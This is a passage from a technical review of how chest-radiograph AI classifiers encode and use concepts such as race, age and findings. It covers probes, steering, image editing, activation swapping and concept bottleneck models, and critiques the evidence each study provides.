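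A readout cannot establish that the network uses a concept, because the output may not depend on the direction a probe finds. An autoencoder's feature could likewise have an accurate name but no effect on the diagnosis. A failed probe does not rule out use either, since it shows only that this probe did not find the concept.

A readout can supply part of the evidence for the matching test. A researcher could fit one probe for the width of the heart and another for the width of the chest, then test both on large people with normal hearts and small people with enlarged ones. If each probe followed its own width, the network would at least have the information needed to calculate a cardiothoracic ratio. The probes would not show whether a later layer compares the two widths. Testing that requires changing one width and measuring the effect on the score.

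## Interventions: whether the network uses what can be decoded

Much of the research on whether radiograph classifiers use what they encode concerns the patient's race. Race is a social category, and radiologists generally do not think they can recognize it on a film. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race (Asian, Black or White). The AUROCs were between 0.97 and 0.99 on chest films from the hospitals that supplied the training data, and between 0.91 and 0.98 on films from other hospitals.

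The researchers looked for the cue but could not find it. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of only 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. Removing the brightest parts of the films, which include bone, made little difference. In most cases, the networks did almost as well with one ninth of the film as with the whole. Some could still predict race from films so heavily filtered that the researchers could not tell they were X-rays. The cue seems to be spread over the whole film, like the hospital cues that Zech and colleagues found.

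Gichoya and colleagues trained networks specifically to recognize race from radiographs. They concluded that AI models appear to use this ability to produce different health outcomes for different racial groups, but their experiments do not show this. A network trained to detect effusions might never extract the same cue, or might encode it but not use it.

### Do disease classifiers use race?

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, tested whether disease classifiers use the protected characteristics that can be decoded from them. They trained copies of DenseNet-121 on CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR and focused on two labels, "pleural effusion" and "no finding". They set each threshold so that the overall false positive rate was 20%.

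At that threshold, the CheXpert classifier gave the "no finding" label to 23% of the Black patients who should not have had it, and the MIMIC-CXR classifier gave it to 25%. But Black patients in both datasets were younger on average and had different rates of disease, so the researchers resampled the test films to match the racial groups in size, age and disease. The error rates for Black patients fell to 20% and 21%, so most of the difference between racial groups came from the make-up of the test sets. A difference remained for effusion on CheXpert, where the classifier detected 72% of effusions in Black patients after resampling, compared with 78% in White patients and 80% in Asian patients.

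The researchers then trained probes to predict race from the classifiers' frozen activations, as Gichoya and colleagues had done earlier. They repeated this with a classifier trained only on radiographs of White patients, a network trained on ordinary photographs, and a network with random weights. The table gives the AUROCs on CheXpert for distinguishing each racial group from the other two.

| Source of the frozen activations | White | Asian | Black |
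|---|---|---|---|
| Disease classifier, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease classifier, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Network trained on photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The photograph network had never processed a radiograph, yet its activations predicted race about as well as the disease classifier's. A good readout therefore doesn't show that training on disease taught a classifier to recognize race or to use it. Glocker and colleagues compare the readout to a diagnostic test with perfect sensitivity but unknown specificity, because it should detect race in any classifier that uses it but may also detect race in one that doesn't.

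In their multitask test, they trained one network to predict disease, sex and race together. It detected disease about as well as the original classifier and predicted race with an average AUROC about 0.17 higher than the readout from the frozen disease classifier. They reasoned that a disease classifier that relied on race would have encoded it nearly as strongly as the multitask network did. The gap therefore suggests that the original classifier did not rely on race, but a classifier could rely on a rough estimate of it.

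Finally, they inspected the directions in which the activations varied most across films. In the disease classifier, the main direction separated films with an effusion from films with no finding, but showed no significant difference between men and women or between Black and White patients. In the multitask network, sex, disease and race mostly varied along different directions. However, the disease classifier's effusion scores differed significantly between Black and White patients, even on the resampled films. Race could have influenced those scores, but so could label errors or differences in how severe the effusions were. The researchers found no strong evidence that the classifiers used race, and warned that their methods could miss weak effects.

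*Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) compared the CheXpert classifier with an encoder trained on more than 800,000 chest films. In the directions most associated with disease, 10 of 12 comparisons between sexes or racial groups found significant differences for the encoder, against 4 of 12 for the classifier. Classifiers built on the encoder also had larger gaps in performance between groups. But the paper compares only two sets of activations, from networks that differ in training data, training method and much else.

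### Changing what a network encodes

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared far more networks in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 on MIMIC-CXR, varying the disease, the training method and the settings. For each, they measured how well a readout could predict age, race or sex from the frozen activations. They also measured the fairness gap, which for most labels is the difference between two groups in the share of cases the classifier misses.

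Networks that encoded these attributes more strongly had larger gaps. The correlation was 0.81 for cardiomegaly and age, 0.71 for effusion and race, and 0.59 for pneumothorax and sex. Correlations like these would be expected if the classifiers used the attributes, but they do not establish that the classifiers did, because a setting that makes a network encode age more strongly could also widen the gap for another reason.

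Some of the training methods intervene on what the activations encode. In adversarial training, a second network tries to predict an attribute, such as age, from the classifier's activations, and the classifier's loss rises when the second network succeeds. The classifier thus learns to detect disease with activations that reveal less about that attribute. In ordinary classifiers, the rate of missed cardiomegaly differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Adversarial training could close this gap with little change in AUROC.

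A small gap at one hospital did not reliably carry over to others. Yang and colleagues compared the gaps on MIMIC-CXR with those on outside datasets for 16 combinations of disease and attribute. In five of them, networks that were fairer on MIMIC-CXR tended to be less fair elsewhere. When Yang and colleagues selected networks using MIMIC-CXR alone, choosing the one that encoded least about the attribute gave smaller gaps elsewhere than choosing the one with the smallest gap. This may be because a network that barely encodes age cannot depend much on a relation between age and disease that changes between hospitals. However, for "no finding", networks with smaller gaps tended to have larger differences in calibration between groups.

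Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, varied the strength of age encoding in small steps. Their networks had one output for effusion and another for age, both fed by the same layers. During training, they multiplied the age output's influence on those layers by one of 25 factors. Positive factors strengthened the layers' encoding of age, and negative factors weakened it. They trained five networks for each factor, 125 in total. They then measured how far a new readout's estimate of age was from the truth, and how much the effusion classifier's error rates changed with age.

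The experiment used NIH films and two altered versions of the training set: a biased one that left out some older patients without an effusion and some younger patients with one, and a balanced one with no age difference between patients with and without an effusion. A negative correlation in the table means that networks that encoded age less accurately tended to be fairer.

| Training films | Age difference, effusion minus no effusion | Correlation between age error and unfairness |
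|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.22 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | −0.67 |
| Balanced | Removed | 0.12, not significant |

The most informative comparison is between networks that encoded age about equally well, with average errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Their performance changed by about 1.6% per decade of age after balanced training and 47% after biased training, so only the networks trained on biased films seem to have relied heavily on age information. Brown and colleagues also found that cardiomegaly classifiers trained on CheXpert were less fair when they encoded race more strongly, with a correlation of 0.47. This does not contradict the findings of Glocker and colleagues, who studied other labels and used tests that could miss weak effects.

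The designs differ in what the researchers change:

| Design | What the researchers change | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling, Glocker and colleagues | The patients in the test set | Correlation |
| Readout from frozen activations, Glocker and colleagues | Nothing in the classifier | Correlation |
| Multitask training and inspection, Glocker and colleagues | The training task of a second network | Comparison of two networks |
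| Encoding against fairness gap, Yang and colleagues | General training settings | Correlation |
| Adversarial training, Yang and colleagues | How strongly training penalizes the encoding | Intervention on training |
| Shortcut testing, Brown and colleagues | How strongly training encourages or penalizes the encoding | Intervention on training |

Experiments that intervene on training compare separate networks. Discouraging a network from encoding age may also change how it represents bone, the aorta or the heart, since all of these change with age. These experiments are good evidence that a way of training leads classifiers to depend on age, but they do not identify the internal state that an existing classifier uses. To identify that state, researchers have to change the activations of a trained network.

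### How steering works

One way to do this is steering, which Bouzid and colleagues tried on MAIRA-2 with directions from a sparse autoencoder. A direction can also come from labelled films. Researchers average a layer's activations over films with a finding to get $\mu_+$, and over films without it to get $\mu_-$. The difference gives a direction $d$, which they scale to length 1. They then add a multiple of it to the activations $a$ of a new film:

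$$d = \frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{\lVert \mu_+ - \mu_- \rVert}, \qquad a' = a + \alpha d$$

The rest of the network runs as usual on $a'$, and the researchers record how the output changes.

For example, suppose a layer has two activations. Two films with an effusion give (3, 5) and (5, 5), which average (4, 5). Two films without an effusion give (1, 0) and (1, 2), which average (1, 1). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so $d$ is (0.6, 0.8). Suppose also the network's effusion score is $z = 0.5a_1 + 0.5a_2 - 3$, and a new film without an effusion has activations (1, 1).

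| Change to the activations | New activations | $z$ | Predicted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | −2 | 0.12 |
| Add 5 units of $d$ | (4, 5) | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| Subtract 5 units of $d$ | (−2, −3) | −5.5 | 0.004 |
| Add 5 units of an unrelated direction, (0.8, −0.6) | (5, −2) | −1.5 | 0.18 |

The last row is a control, a push of the same size in an unrelated direction. It raises $z$ by 0.5, compared with 3.5 for the effusion direction, so the size of the push does not explain the effect. In a real network, a large push in almost any direction could disrupt the many layers that follow the one being steered.

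In a classifier like CheXNet, anyone with the weights can calculate how far a direction for race moves the effusion score at the last step, without running an experiment. Adding one unit of a direction $d$ changes a label's score by exactly $\sum_k w_k d_k$, where $w_k$ are the weights for that label. It is harder to find a direction that represents race alone and not also the age and illnesses of the patients in each group.

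### Steering Harrison.Rad 1.5

Mall and colleagues, who work for Harrison.ai, applied steering to the company's report-writing system, Harrison.Rad 1.5. Because the system writes text, the results, like those for MAIRA-2, apply only loosely to classifiers. But few studies of radiograph systems report probes and interventions for so many findings.

Researchers computed a direction for each of 17 findings and devices on chest films, using activations at the last position of the question in the part of the system that writes text. Probes along these directions had a mean AUROC of 0.873 on new data. For films without a given finding, the researchers then added or subtracted its direction at every position in the text. At strength 1, the added vector was as long as the layer's average activation vector, so this was a large change.

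They measured the change in the logit, or raw score, of the first token of the finding's name. A rise of 1 would multiply that token's odds by about 2.7 if no other token's score changed.

| Finding or device | Probe AUROC | Subtract, strength 1 | Add, strength 1 | Add, strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoliosis (curved spine) | 0.999 | −6.10 | +2.66 | +1.31 |
| Hyperinflation | 0.995 | −3.49 | +4.21 | +4.71 |
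| Breathing tube | 0.965 | −1.02 | +0.91 | +0.50 |
| Pacemaker | 0.956 | −2.18 | +5.86 | +7.61 |
| Rib fracture | 0.934 | −3.59 | +0.71 | +0.95 |
| Pleural thickening | 0.917 | −2.35 | +1.64 | +1.13 |
| Air under the skin | 0.915 | −3.55 | −0.53 | −1.87 |
| Central line | 0.897 | −0.60 | −2.13 | −2.63 |
| Pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) | 0.853 | −2.72 | +3.12 | +3.49 |
| Pneumonia | 0.843 | −3.82 | +1.09 | −0.57 |
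| Cardiomegaly | 0.832 | −4.32 | +1.36 | +1.39 |
| Lung collapse | 0.799 | −3.22 | −2.56 | −4.54 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.797 | −3.65 | −0.60 | −2.64 |
| Ground-glass opacity | 0.791 | −1.39 | −1.24 | −1.77 |
| Atelectasis | 0.785 | −4.44 | −7.44 | −7.63 |
| Consolidation | 0.781 | −2.22 | −1.88 | −1.48 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.776 | −2.01 | −3.20 | −4.95 |

Eight of the 17 directions, including cardiomegaly and pacemaker, raised the word's score when added and lowered it when subtracted. Pneumonia gave mixed results. Adding or subtracting any of the other eight lowered the score.

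Mall and colleagues classify these eight directions as reliable for detecting and suppressing the finding, but not for inducing it. However, a large shift in any direction could lower the correct medical term's score if it disrupts the later layers. Testing a random direction of the same length would check for this, but they report no such control. The films also lacked the finding, so subtracting the direction did not remove anything the system had detected.

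The effects of adding and subtracting a direction allow a rough check of what it does. Their average is the part that does not depend on the sign of the push. Half their difference (adding minus subtracting) is the part that does, and it should be positive if the direction works as named. For pneumothorax, the average is −2.1 and half the difference is +1.5, so the direction may have a real effect in addition to a general disruption. For pleural effusion, the values are −2.6 and −0.6, so adding "effusion" lowered the score more than subtracting it did. The same is true of atelectasis and central lines.

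The eight directions that raised the score when added and lowered it when subtracted are better evidence. If the directions were unrelated to the words, the reverse pattern should be about as common. The study also covered 24 findings on films of bones and joints, where 11 directions worked as expected and 13 lowered the score whether added or subtracted. Across all 41 findings, the expected pattern occurred 19 times and the reverse pattern never did. It is therefore unlikely that all 19 were accidents, although related findings are not independent tests.

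It is less clear how specific the effects are, because the published results give only the effect of each direction on its own word. Adding the pacemaker direction might also raise the scores for "catheter" and "cardiomegaly". If the researchers scored only the first piece of each full name, "pleural effusion" and "pleural thickening" also share a target, whose score rose with one direction and fell with the other. Comparing whole reports, as Bouzid and colleagues did, is a better way to catch side effects.

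The directions also overlap in ways that make medical sense. On a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular, atelectasis and consolidation score 0.77, and central lines and breathing tubes score 0.75. Mall and colleagues conclude that the system groups findings as a radiologist would, which is relevant to the matching test for an explicit model. A simpler explanation is that patients in intensive care often have both a central line and a breathing tube, so the averages behind the two directions come partly from the same kinds of films. Whatever the cause, steering one unit towards "central line" also moves the activations 0.75 units towards "breathing tube".

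The study also used heat maps to check where the system found its evidence. A map counted as a hit if its brightest region fell within the area experts had marked. On chest films, the hit rate was 90.2%, but only 61.2% of the answers were correct. On fracture films, the hit rate was 78.7%, and 90.2% of the answers were correct. Therefore, at least 29% of the chest cases had a hit but a wrong answer, and at least 11% of the fracture cases had a correct answer without a hit.

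Mall and colleagues take the chest result as evidence that the answers have a basis in the image. But a hit rate depends on the size of the marked area, and they don't compare theirs with the hit rate of a map that always highlights the same part of the chest. The fracture result is ambiguous, as any misplaced map is. Covering the marked area and asking the question again would help to interpret it.

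### Inserting a disease into a film

Researchers can also intervene on the film, although this does not identify an internal state. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *RoentMod*, built a free tool that adds a finding to a real chest film. It combines RoentGen, an image generator trained on MIMIC-CXR, with a general method for modifying pictures, as follows:

1. An encoder compresses the original film into a smaller grid of numbers.
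2. The program adds random noise to the grid. More noise allows a larger change.
3. RoentGen removes the noise step by step, guided by a written request such as "right upper lobe mass".
4. A decoder turns the grid back into a film.

Because the noise hides only part of the original, the result should still look like the same patient. Two radiology readers assessed 800 edited films made from 100 films with no recorded finding, and judged 93% of the edited films realistic. The requested finding was present in 92% of films edited to show cardiomegaly, 97% for pulmonary oedema, 93% for effusion, 89% for pneumonia, and 99% each for hernia and a lung mass. Emphysema and lung nodules appeared less reliably, so the researchers dropped them.

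Cooke and colleagues then ran four existing networks on normal MIMIC-CXR films and on edited copies with one finding added. Two were classifiers from TorchXRayVision, a public software library, and two were larger pretrained networks, ELIXR-B and Ark+. If a network assessed each finding separately, adding a hernia should have raised its hernia score and left its pneumonia score unchanged. All four networks changed their scores for findings other than the one added.

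ELIXR-B's scores for pneumonia and oedema rose by 58 to 75 percentile points, depending on the finding added. Ark+ was the least affected, but adding a lung mass still raised its scores for the other findings by 20 to 58 points. Of the two TorchXRayVision classifiers, the one trained on NIH films alone was less affected than the one trained on several datasets. The researchers conclude that the networks use other diseases as shortcuts, so a film with one abnormality scores higher for all the others too.

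Percentiles can exaggerate such changes. If most normal films have hernia scores between 0.001 and 0.01, a rise from 0.002 to 0.009 would move a film above most of the others, but a hernia would still be unlikely. Some of the rises also make medical sense. Heart failure can cause both oedema and an enlarged heart, so evidence of one is some evidence of the other. This explanation is less convincing for oedema and hernia, which are not as closely connected.

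The researchers also trained a new classifier on real NIH films and edited copies. The table compares its AUROCs with those of the TorchXRayVision classifier trained on NIH films alone. CheXpert has no label for hernia.

| Finding | NIH: ordinary | NIH: with edited films | CheXpert: ordinary | CheXpert: with edited films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly | 0.907 | 0.950 | 0.734 | 0.798 |
| Pulmonary oedema | 0.766 | 0.901 | 0.702 | 0.762 |
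| Pleural effusion | 0.862 | 0.909 | 0.822 | 0.851 |
| Pneumonia | 0.678 | 0.746 | 0.525 | 0.549 |
| Hernia | 0.820 | 0.922 | – | – |
| Lung mass | 0.810 | 0.854 | 0.565 | 0.578 |

On PadChest, the new classifier also did better on five of the six findings and slightly worse on lung mass. Most of the unwanted rises on edited films disappeared, but this is weak evidence on its own, because the classifier had trained on films from the same editor and might have learned patterns specific to that editor. The improvement on real films from other hospitals is more convincing, though the classifier's AUROCs for pneumonia and lung mass on CheXpert were still poor.

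Retraining also made the classifier tend to score other findings too low when one was present. Each edited film had exactly one requested finding, so the classifier had apparently learned that one disease makes the others less likely, which is wrong for a hospital where many patients have several.

### Do the edits change only one thing?

These tests depend on each edit changing only the requested finding, and RoentMod's edits do not always do this. When the request was for oedema, readers also found cardiomegaly in 92% of the films. For each of the other requested findings, they found it in 35% to 50%. A classifier whose cardiomegaly score rises on such films may be correctly detecting cardiomegaly that the edit introduced.

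Enlarged hearts do not explain the whole result, because Cooke and colleagues report the median change. If 40% of the films edited to show a mass also have an enlarged heart, a classifier that responded only to enlarged hearts would leave the scores of the other 60% unchanged, and the median change would be about zero. A clear rise in the median therefore needs another explanation, such as a shortcut or an increase in heart size too small for the readers to report. But nearly all the films edited to show oedema had large hearts, so a response to enlarged hearts alone could raise their median.

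The researchers acknowledge that the editor could also leave traces that people cannot see. Every pixel passes through the encoder, the noise and the decoder, so contrast and sharpness may change even where the anatomy does not. Zhang and colleagues showed that networks can learn to recognize such differences. A good control would pass each film through the same steps with a request for a normal chest. If the scores still rose, the cause would be the editing process rather than the disease.

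Other image editors make different compromises. As Cooke and colleagues describe them, RadEdit changes only the area a person has marked, which protects the rest of the film but requires a mark on every image. PRISM needs no marks and produces sharper films, but its evaluation relied on changes in a classifier's predictions rather than radiologists' judgments, which is circular if the aim is to find out what classifiers respond to. An older method, Gifsplanation, alters a film only enough to change a given classifier's prediction. This can reveal what the classifier responds to, but the altered film may not show anything a radiologist would call a disease.

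Even adding cardiomegaly to a film without changing anything else would not distinguish a network that measures the heart from one that adds up clues. Films with the chest widened by known amounts might distinguish them, but a text prompt gives little control over exact widths.

### Removing and swapping activations

Ablation and activation swapping are more direct tests of what a network uses. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) groups them as methods that replace chosen activations with other values, such as zeros, averages, random noise or activations from a different input.

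The result of an intervention can depend on the value that replaces an activation. Suppose one activation represents the width of the heart in centimeters and averages 14 across all patients. Setting it to zero would correspond to a heart with no width, which never occurred in training, so the output may change merely because the later layers receive such an unusual input. Setting it to 14 removes the information specific to this patient and keeps the value ordinary. If the cardiomegaly score then no longer distinguishes large hearts from small ones, the network was using the activation.

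Swapping takes the replacement from another film. Researchers can swap a whole layer's activations, or only the part that lies along a direction $d$. If $a$ is the activation vector of the film they are testing and $b$ that of the other film, the second kind of swap is

$$a' = a + \big[(b-a)\cdot d\big]\,d$$

With the direction (0.6, 0.8) from the steering example, let $a$ be (1, 1) and $b$ be (5, 3). The difference along $d$ is 4, so $a'$ is (3.4, 4.2). The effusion score rises from −2 to 0.8, while the other film scores 1. The swap closes 93% of the gap between the two films, so nearly all of the difference in their scores depends on this direction. The size of the push comes from a real film, unlike in steering, so the swap is less likely to produce activations unlike any that occurred in training.

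*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) applied swapping to a vision transformer that counts simple shapes. The researchers ran the model on an image with two shapes and on the same image with the second shape removed. Copying the activations at the second shape's position into the one-shape run changed the answer from one to two, but only in the early layers. In the middle layers, copying the activations at the first shape's position from the one-shape run into the two-shape run changed the answer from two to one, although that shape was present in both images. By then, the activations at that position apparently carried information about the total. A concept can therefore affect the output from different positions in different layers, so an experiment on a single layer may miss its effect.

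It is unclear how many researchers have applied ablation or swapping to ordinary classifiers of radiographs. None of the studies of race, steering or edited films described above did. Among studies of classifiers, Achara and colleagues came closest by reducing the influence of suspect regions of the film, but a region can contain many concepts.

Such experiments would need their own controls. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends also swapping unrelated states, which serves the same purpose as steering in a random direction. It also warns that a failed swap is ambiguous. The network may hold the same information in several places, so that replacing one copy changes nothing, or the concept may be spread over more directions than the researchers replaced. The same problem affects attempts to remove a bias from a network. *ShortKit-ML*, a toolkit for finding shortcuts in medical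 image encoders, notes that directions associated with a bias may persist after researchers have tried to project them out.

Swapping activations between two films is most informative when the films differ in only one respect. Such pairs are hard to find among real patients, but researchers could make them with an image editor. For a pneumothorax classifier, they could erase the chest drain from a film, leave the collapsed lung unchanged, and copy activations from the edited film into the run on the original, one layer at a time. If replacing only the activation along the direction that encodes the drain lowered the pneumothorax score as much as erasing the drain did, they would have found the internal state through which the classifier uses the drain as a shortcut.

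## Classifiers built around explicit findings and measurements

Developers can build a system that first computes named measurements or findings and then bases its answer on those alone. They then don't have to search a finished network for an explicit model of the heart or lungs, and a radiologist can check each intermediate result against the radiograph. Several studies also test an ordinary network on the same images, which gives some idea of how much the explicit steps reduce accuracy.

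### Outline, measure, apply a rule

A system can detect cardiomegaly in three steps. A neural network outlines the heart and lungs, a short program measures the greatest width of the heart and of the chest, and a rule reports an enlarged heart if the heart is more than half as wide as the chest. This is a working version of the imaginary measuring system, and it meets all four tests for an explicit model by design.

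Only the steps after the outline are explicit, however. An ordinary network draws the outline, and its activations are no easier to interpret than a classifier's. Any error in the outline also carries over into the ratio. *AnyCXR* reported a seemingly high Dice score of 0.88 for outlines of the heart and vessels. If an outline has the right shape but is too large by a factor $s$ in both directions, it contains the whole heart and its Dice score is $2/(1+s^2)$. A score of 0.88 then corresponds to an $s$ of 1.13, so a heart with a true ratio of 0.45 would measure 0.51 and count as enlarged.

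Errors in real outlines are less systematic than this. Much of the disagreement may also be at the top of the heart, where the heart merges with the large vessels and outlining errors do not change the width. Developers still need to test the widths directly, because a good overlap score does not guarantee that they are accurate.

### Bone age, one bone at a time

Bone age measures how far a child's skeleton has matured. Doctors estimate it from a radiograph of the hand and wrist, using either the Greulich and Pyle atlas or the Tanner-Whitehouse scoring method. BoneXpert, a program from the Danish company Visiana, applies both methods automatically in under 15 seconds. *Current and emerging artificial intelligence applications for pediatric musculoskeletal radiology* reports, citing a personal communication, that more than 150 European departments were using it in November 2020.

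The same article describes BoneXpert's method as traditional machine learning. The program predicts bone age from scores for shape, brightness and texture, which it obtains by principal component analysis. For shape, this means describing each bone's outline as an average outline plus a few typical variations:

$$x \approx \bar{x} + \sum_i b_i \phi_i$$

Here $x$ is the list of coordinates along the outline, $\bar{x}$ is the average outline, each $\phi_i$ is one way outlines vary, and the score $b_i$ is how far this bone varies in that way. One variation might be the widening of the bone's end as a child grows. Because the program analyses each bone individually, a doctor can see which ones made a child's skeleton look advanced or delayed.

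Other people can also recombine results that are reported separately. *Comparison of bone age assessment using manual Greulich and Pyle method* tested BoneXpert on South African children. The researchers tried different weights for the carpal bones (the small bones of the wrist) and the tubular bones (the longer ones), which they could not have done with a network that returned only one age per film. Equal weights agreed best with manual readings, with a typical difference (root mean square) of 0.84 years. This figure may be slightly optimistic if they chose the weights on the same children.

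End-to-end networks take the whole radiograph and return a single age. *Accuracy and self-validation of automated bone age determination* reports a mean absolute deviation of 4.1 months for BoneXpert and 4.9 months for a prominent deep learning method. The paper lists these figures among BoneXpert's advantages, but the difference is only about three weeks. It is reasonable to conclude that the explicit method is about as accurate as the deep learning method, but not that being explicit made it more accurate.

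BoneXpert also rejects films that it cannot analyse reliably. The article puts the rejection rate at 0.4%. In *Automated Determination of Bone Age in a Modern Chinese Population*, the program rejected 30 films and analysed 6,026. Most of the 30 were poor images or showed bones too immature for the program, but 12 were of good quality. An older review, *Automated Bone Age Assessment*, gives higher rates of about 1% for poor image quality and, in some cases, up to 18% for the two forearm bones.

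Earlier versions of BoneXpert did not cover boys with a bone age under 2.5 years or girls with a bone age under 2. They automatically rejected most films of these younger children, but users had to exclude the rest. Version 3 covers newborns. According to the same article, deep learning methods may be less reliable below the age of 2 because their training sets usually contain very few such children.

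An end-to-end network returns an age for any image, even a radiograph of a foot, with no warning unless its developers add a separate check. If someone rotates a film or covers part of it, BoneXpert's outlines may fit badly, and the program can then reject the film. This difference is expected from the designs, and a proper test would give both systems the same altered films and count the wrong ages each one reported.

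### Concept bottleneck models

Many diagnoses do not follow from one or two widths. A concept bottleneck model replaces the measurements with a list of findings. One network, $g$, predicts a score for each finding from the image $x$, and a second, usually simpler function $f$ computes the diagnosis from those scores:

$$\hat c_k = g_k(x), \qquad \hat y = f(\hat c_1, \dots, \hat c_m)$$

Developers can train the two stages separately, fitting $g$ to findings that people have recorded and $f$ to the relation between recorded findings and diagnoses. Or they can train both together with a combined loss:

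$$\text{loss} = L_y(\hat y, y) + \lambda \sum_k L_c(\hat c_k, c_k)$$

The first term penalizes wrong diagnoses and the second penalizes wrong findings. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much the findings matter.

Koh and colleagues introduced these models in 2020. One task was to grade osteoarthritis on knee radiographs from findings such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The design lets a doctor correct a finding and see the grade change. For example, the grade might be 0.8 times the narrowing plus 0.5 times the spurs, each scored from 0 to 3. If the network scores the narrowing as 1 and the spurs as 2, the grade is 1.8. A doctor who sees severe narrowing can change the 1 to a 3, and the grade rises to 3.4.

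Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted findings with those recorded in the dataset. Their experiment therefore measured how much correct findings help the second stage, but not how often a busy doctor would notice a wrong finding or how often the doctor's correction would be wrong.

### When a finding's score carries something else

Leakage occurs when a finding's score, a number between 0 and 1, carries information about something other than that finding. Suppose a bottleneck has only one finding, an enlarged heart, and has to predict heart failure. Suppose also that half of the patients with enlarged hearts have pacemakers, and that 80% of those with pacemakers have heart failure, compared with 40% of those without. The model could then improve its predictions by giving higher enlarged-heart scores to the patients with pacemakers.

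If the score represents only the heart, both groups get the same score, and the best prediction for everyone is 60%, with an average loss of 0.67. But joint training can lower the loss to 0.59 by giving the two groups slightly different scores, $s$, and computing the diagnosis from $z = 9s - 7.15$.

| Film | Score for "enlarged heart" | Predicted probability of heart failure |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 0.95 | 0.80 |
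| Enlarged heart, no pacemaker | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Either film, after a doctor changes the score to 1 | 1.00 | 0.86 |

Both original scores are well above 0.5, so a radiologist would read "enlarged heart" on both films and agree. The AUROC for the finding may be excellent even though the second stage is using the pacemaker, which is not on the list. Correction also stops working, because a doctor who enters 1 to confirm the enlarged heart on the second film more than doubles the predicted probability of heart failure, although the finding was already right.

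Developers can round each score to 0 or 1 before computing the diagnosis, which removes the difference between 0.95 and 0.75. This works less well with a long list of findings, since 11 yes-or-no findings allow 2,048 combinations and joint training could use some of them as a code. Training the two stages separately avoids rewarding such a code. Developers can also add the missing finding, here the pacemaker, to make its influence visible, or restrict which findings may affect which diagnoses. To check for leakage, they can test whether the scores predict the diagnosis better than the recorded findings do.

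None of these remedies makes the findings trustworthy. A network trained only to detect enlarged hearts may still give higher scores to films with pacemakers, because the two occur together in the training data. Cooke and colleagues found that ordinary classifiers raised their scores for several findings when an editor added just one. A bottleneck built from such scores would have the same problem in its first stage, even though its second stage is explicit.

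### Diseases that generate findings

Most concept bottleneck models predict a disease from findings. Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2026), in *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, reverse this direction because diseases cause findings. Their system, XpertCausal, models how likely each finding is when a patient has a given set of diseases, then infers the diseases from the findings on a radiograph.

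A radiologist decided which of 11 findings could result from each of six labels, and whether the link was strong or weak. An enlarged heart, for example, has a strong link to cardiac failure and no other links. Opacities have weak links to cardiac failure, pneumonia and suspected cancer. Training adjusts the strength of each link but can't create one that the radiologist ruled out. The probability of finding $k$ is

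$$P(c_k=1 \mid y) = 1-(1-\lambda_k)\prod_{j:\,y_j=1}(1-\eta_{jk})$$

where $\eta_{jk}$ is the strength of the link from disease $j$, and $\lambda_k$ is the chance that the finding appears for some other reason. This is a "noisy-OR" model, in which each disease present gets an independent chance to produce the finding. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each combination of diseases:

$$P(y \mid c) = \frac{P(c \mid y)\,P(y)}{\sum_{y'} P(c \mid y')\,P(y')}$$

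Six labels allow at most 64 combinations, so a computer can check them all.

An example with invented numbers shows what this structure adds. Suppose pneumonia and heart failure each affect 10% of patients, independently. Each has a link of 0.5 to opacities, heart failure has a link of 0.7 to an enlarged heart, and both findings have a 0.05 chance of appearing for other reasons. If a film shows opacities and heart size is unknown, the probability of pneumonia is 38%. If the heart is also enlarged, that probability falls to 18%, because heart failure is now a likely explanation for the opacities. On a film without opacities, the probability of pneumonia is 5% whatever the size of the heart. A simple weighted sum could also count an enlarged heart against pneumonia, but it would do so whether or not the film showed opacities.

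Rafferty and colleagues compared XpertCausal with three other systems on 40,083 pairs of films and reports from MIMIC-CXR. All four used the same network design, InceptionV3, to read the image. The last column gives the expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies.

| System | AUROC | F1 | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 0.683 | 0.612 | 0.038 |
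| Findings, then a decision tree | 0.736 | 0.680 | 0.025 |
| Causal model, all links learned from data | 0.763 | 0.685 | 0.010 |
| XpertCausal | 0.797 | 0.711 | 0.008 |

The three bottlenecks use the same predicted findings, which makes comparing them informative. The radiologist's restrictions seem to have helped. Without them, training produced some strange links, including one of 0.46 from pneumothorax to "unremarkable", so a predicted collapsed lung made the model more likely to classify a film as normal.

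The ordinary classifier is a weak baseline because it learned only from the six labels, whereas the bottlenecks also had 11 labelled findings per film. A fairer baseline would predict all 17 labels from the image, with no bottleneck. The same software also extracted both the findings and the diagnoses from the same reports. Some of the findings are themselves close to diagnoses. "Infection" and "pneumonitis" both have strong links to pneumonia, so a system that predicts "infection" from the image has already largely diagnosed pneumonia, in a stage that offers no explanation.

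The calibration result needs similar caution because the researchers removed some of the films with no relevant finding before they set aside the test films, so the test frequencies differ from the hospital's. XpertCausal also passes probabilities, rather than yes-or-no findings, to its second stage, and these could carry the kind of extra information described in the leakage example. The average AUROC for the findings was 0.801. Individual findings ranged from 0.725 for consolidation to 0.907 for "unremarkable", with an enlarged heart at 0.865.

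### Building a classifier from discovered patterns

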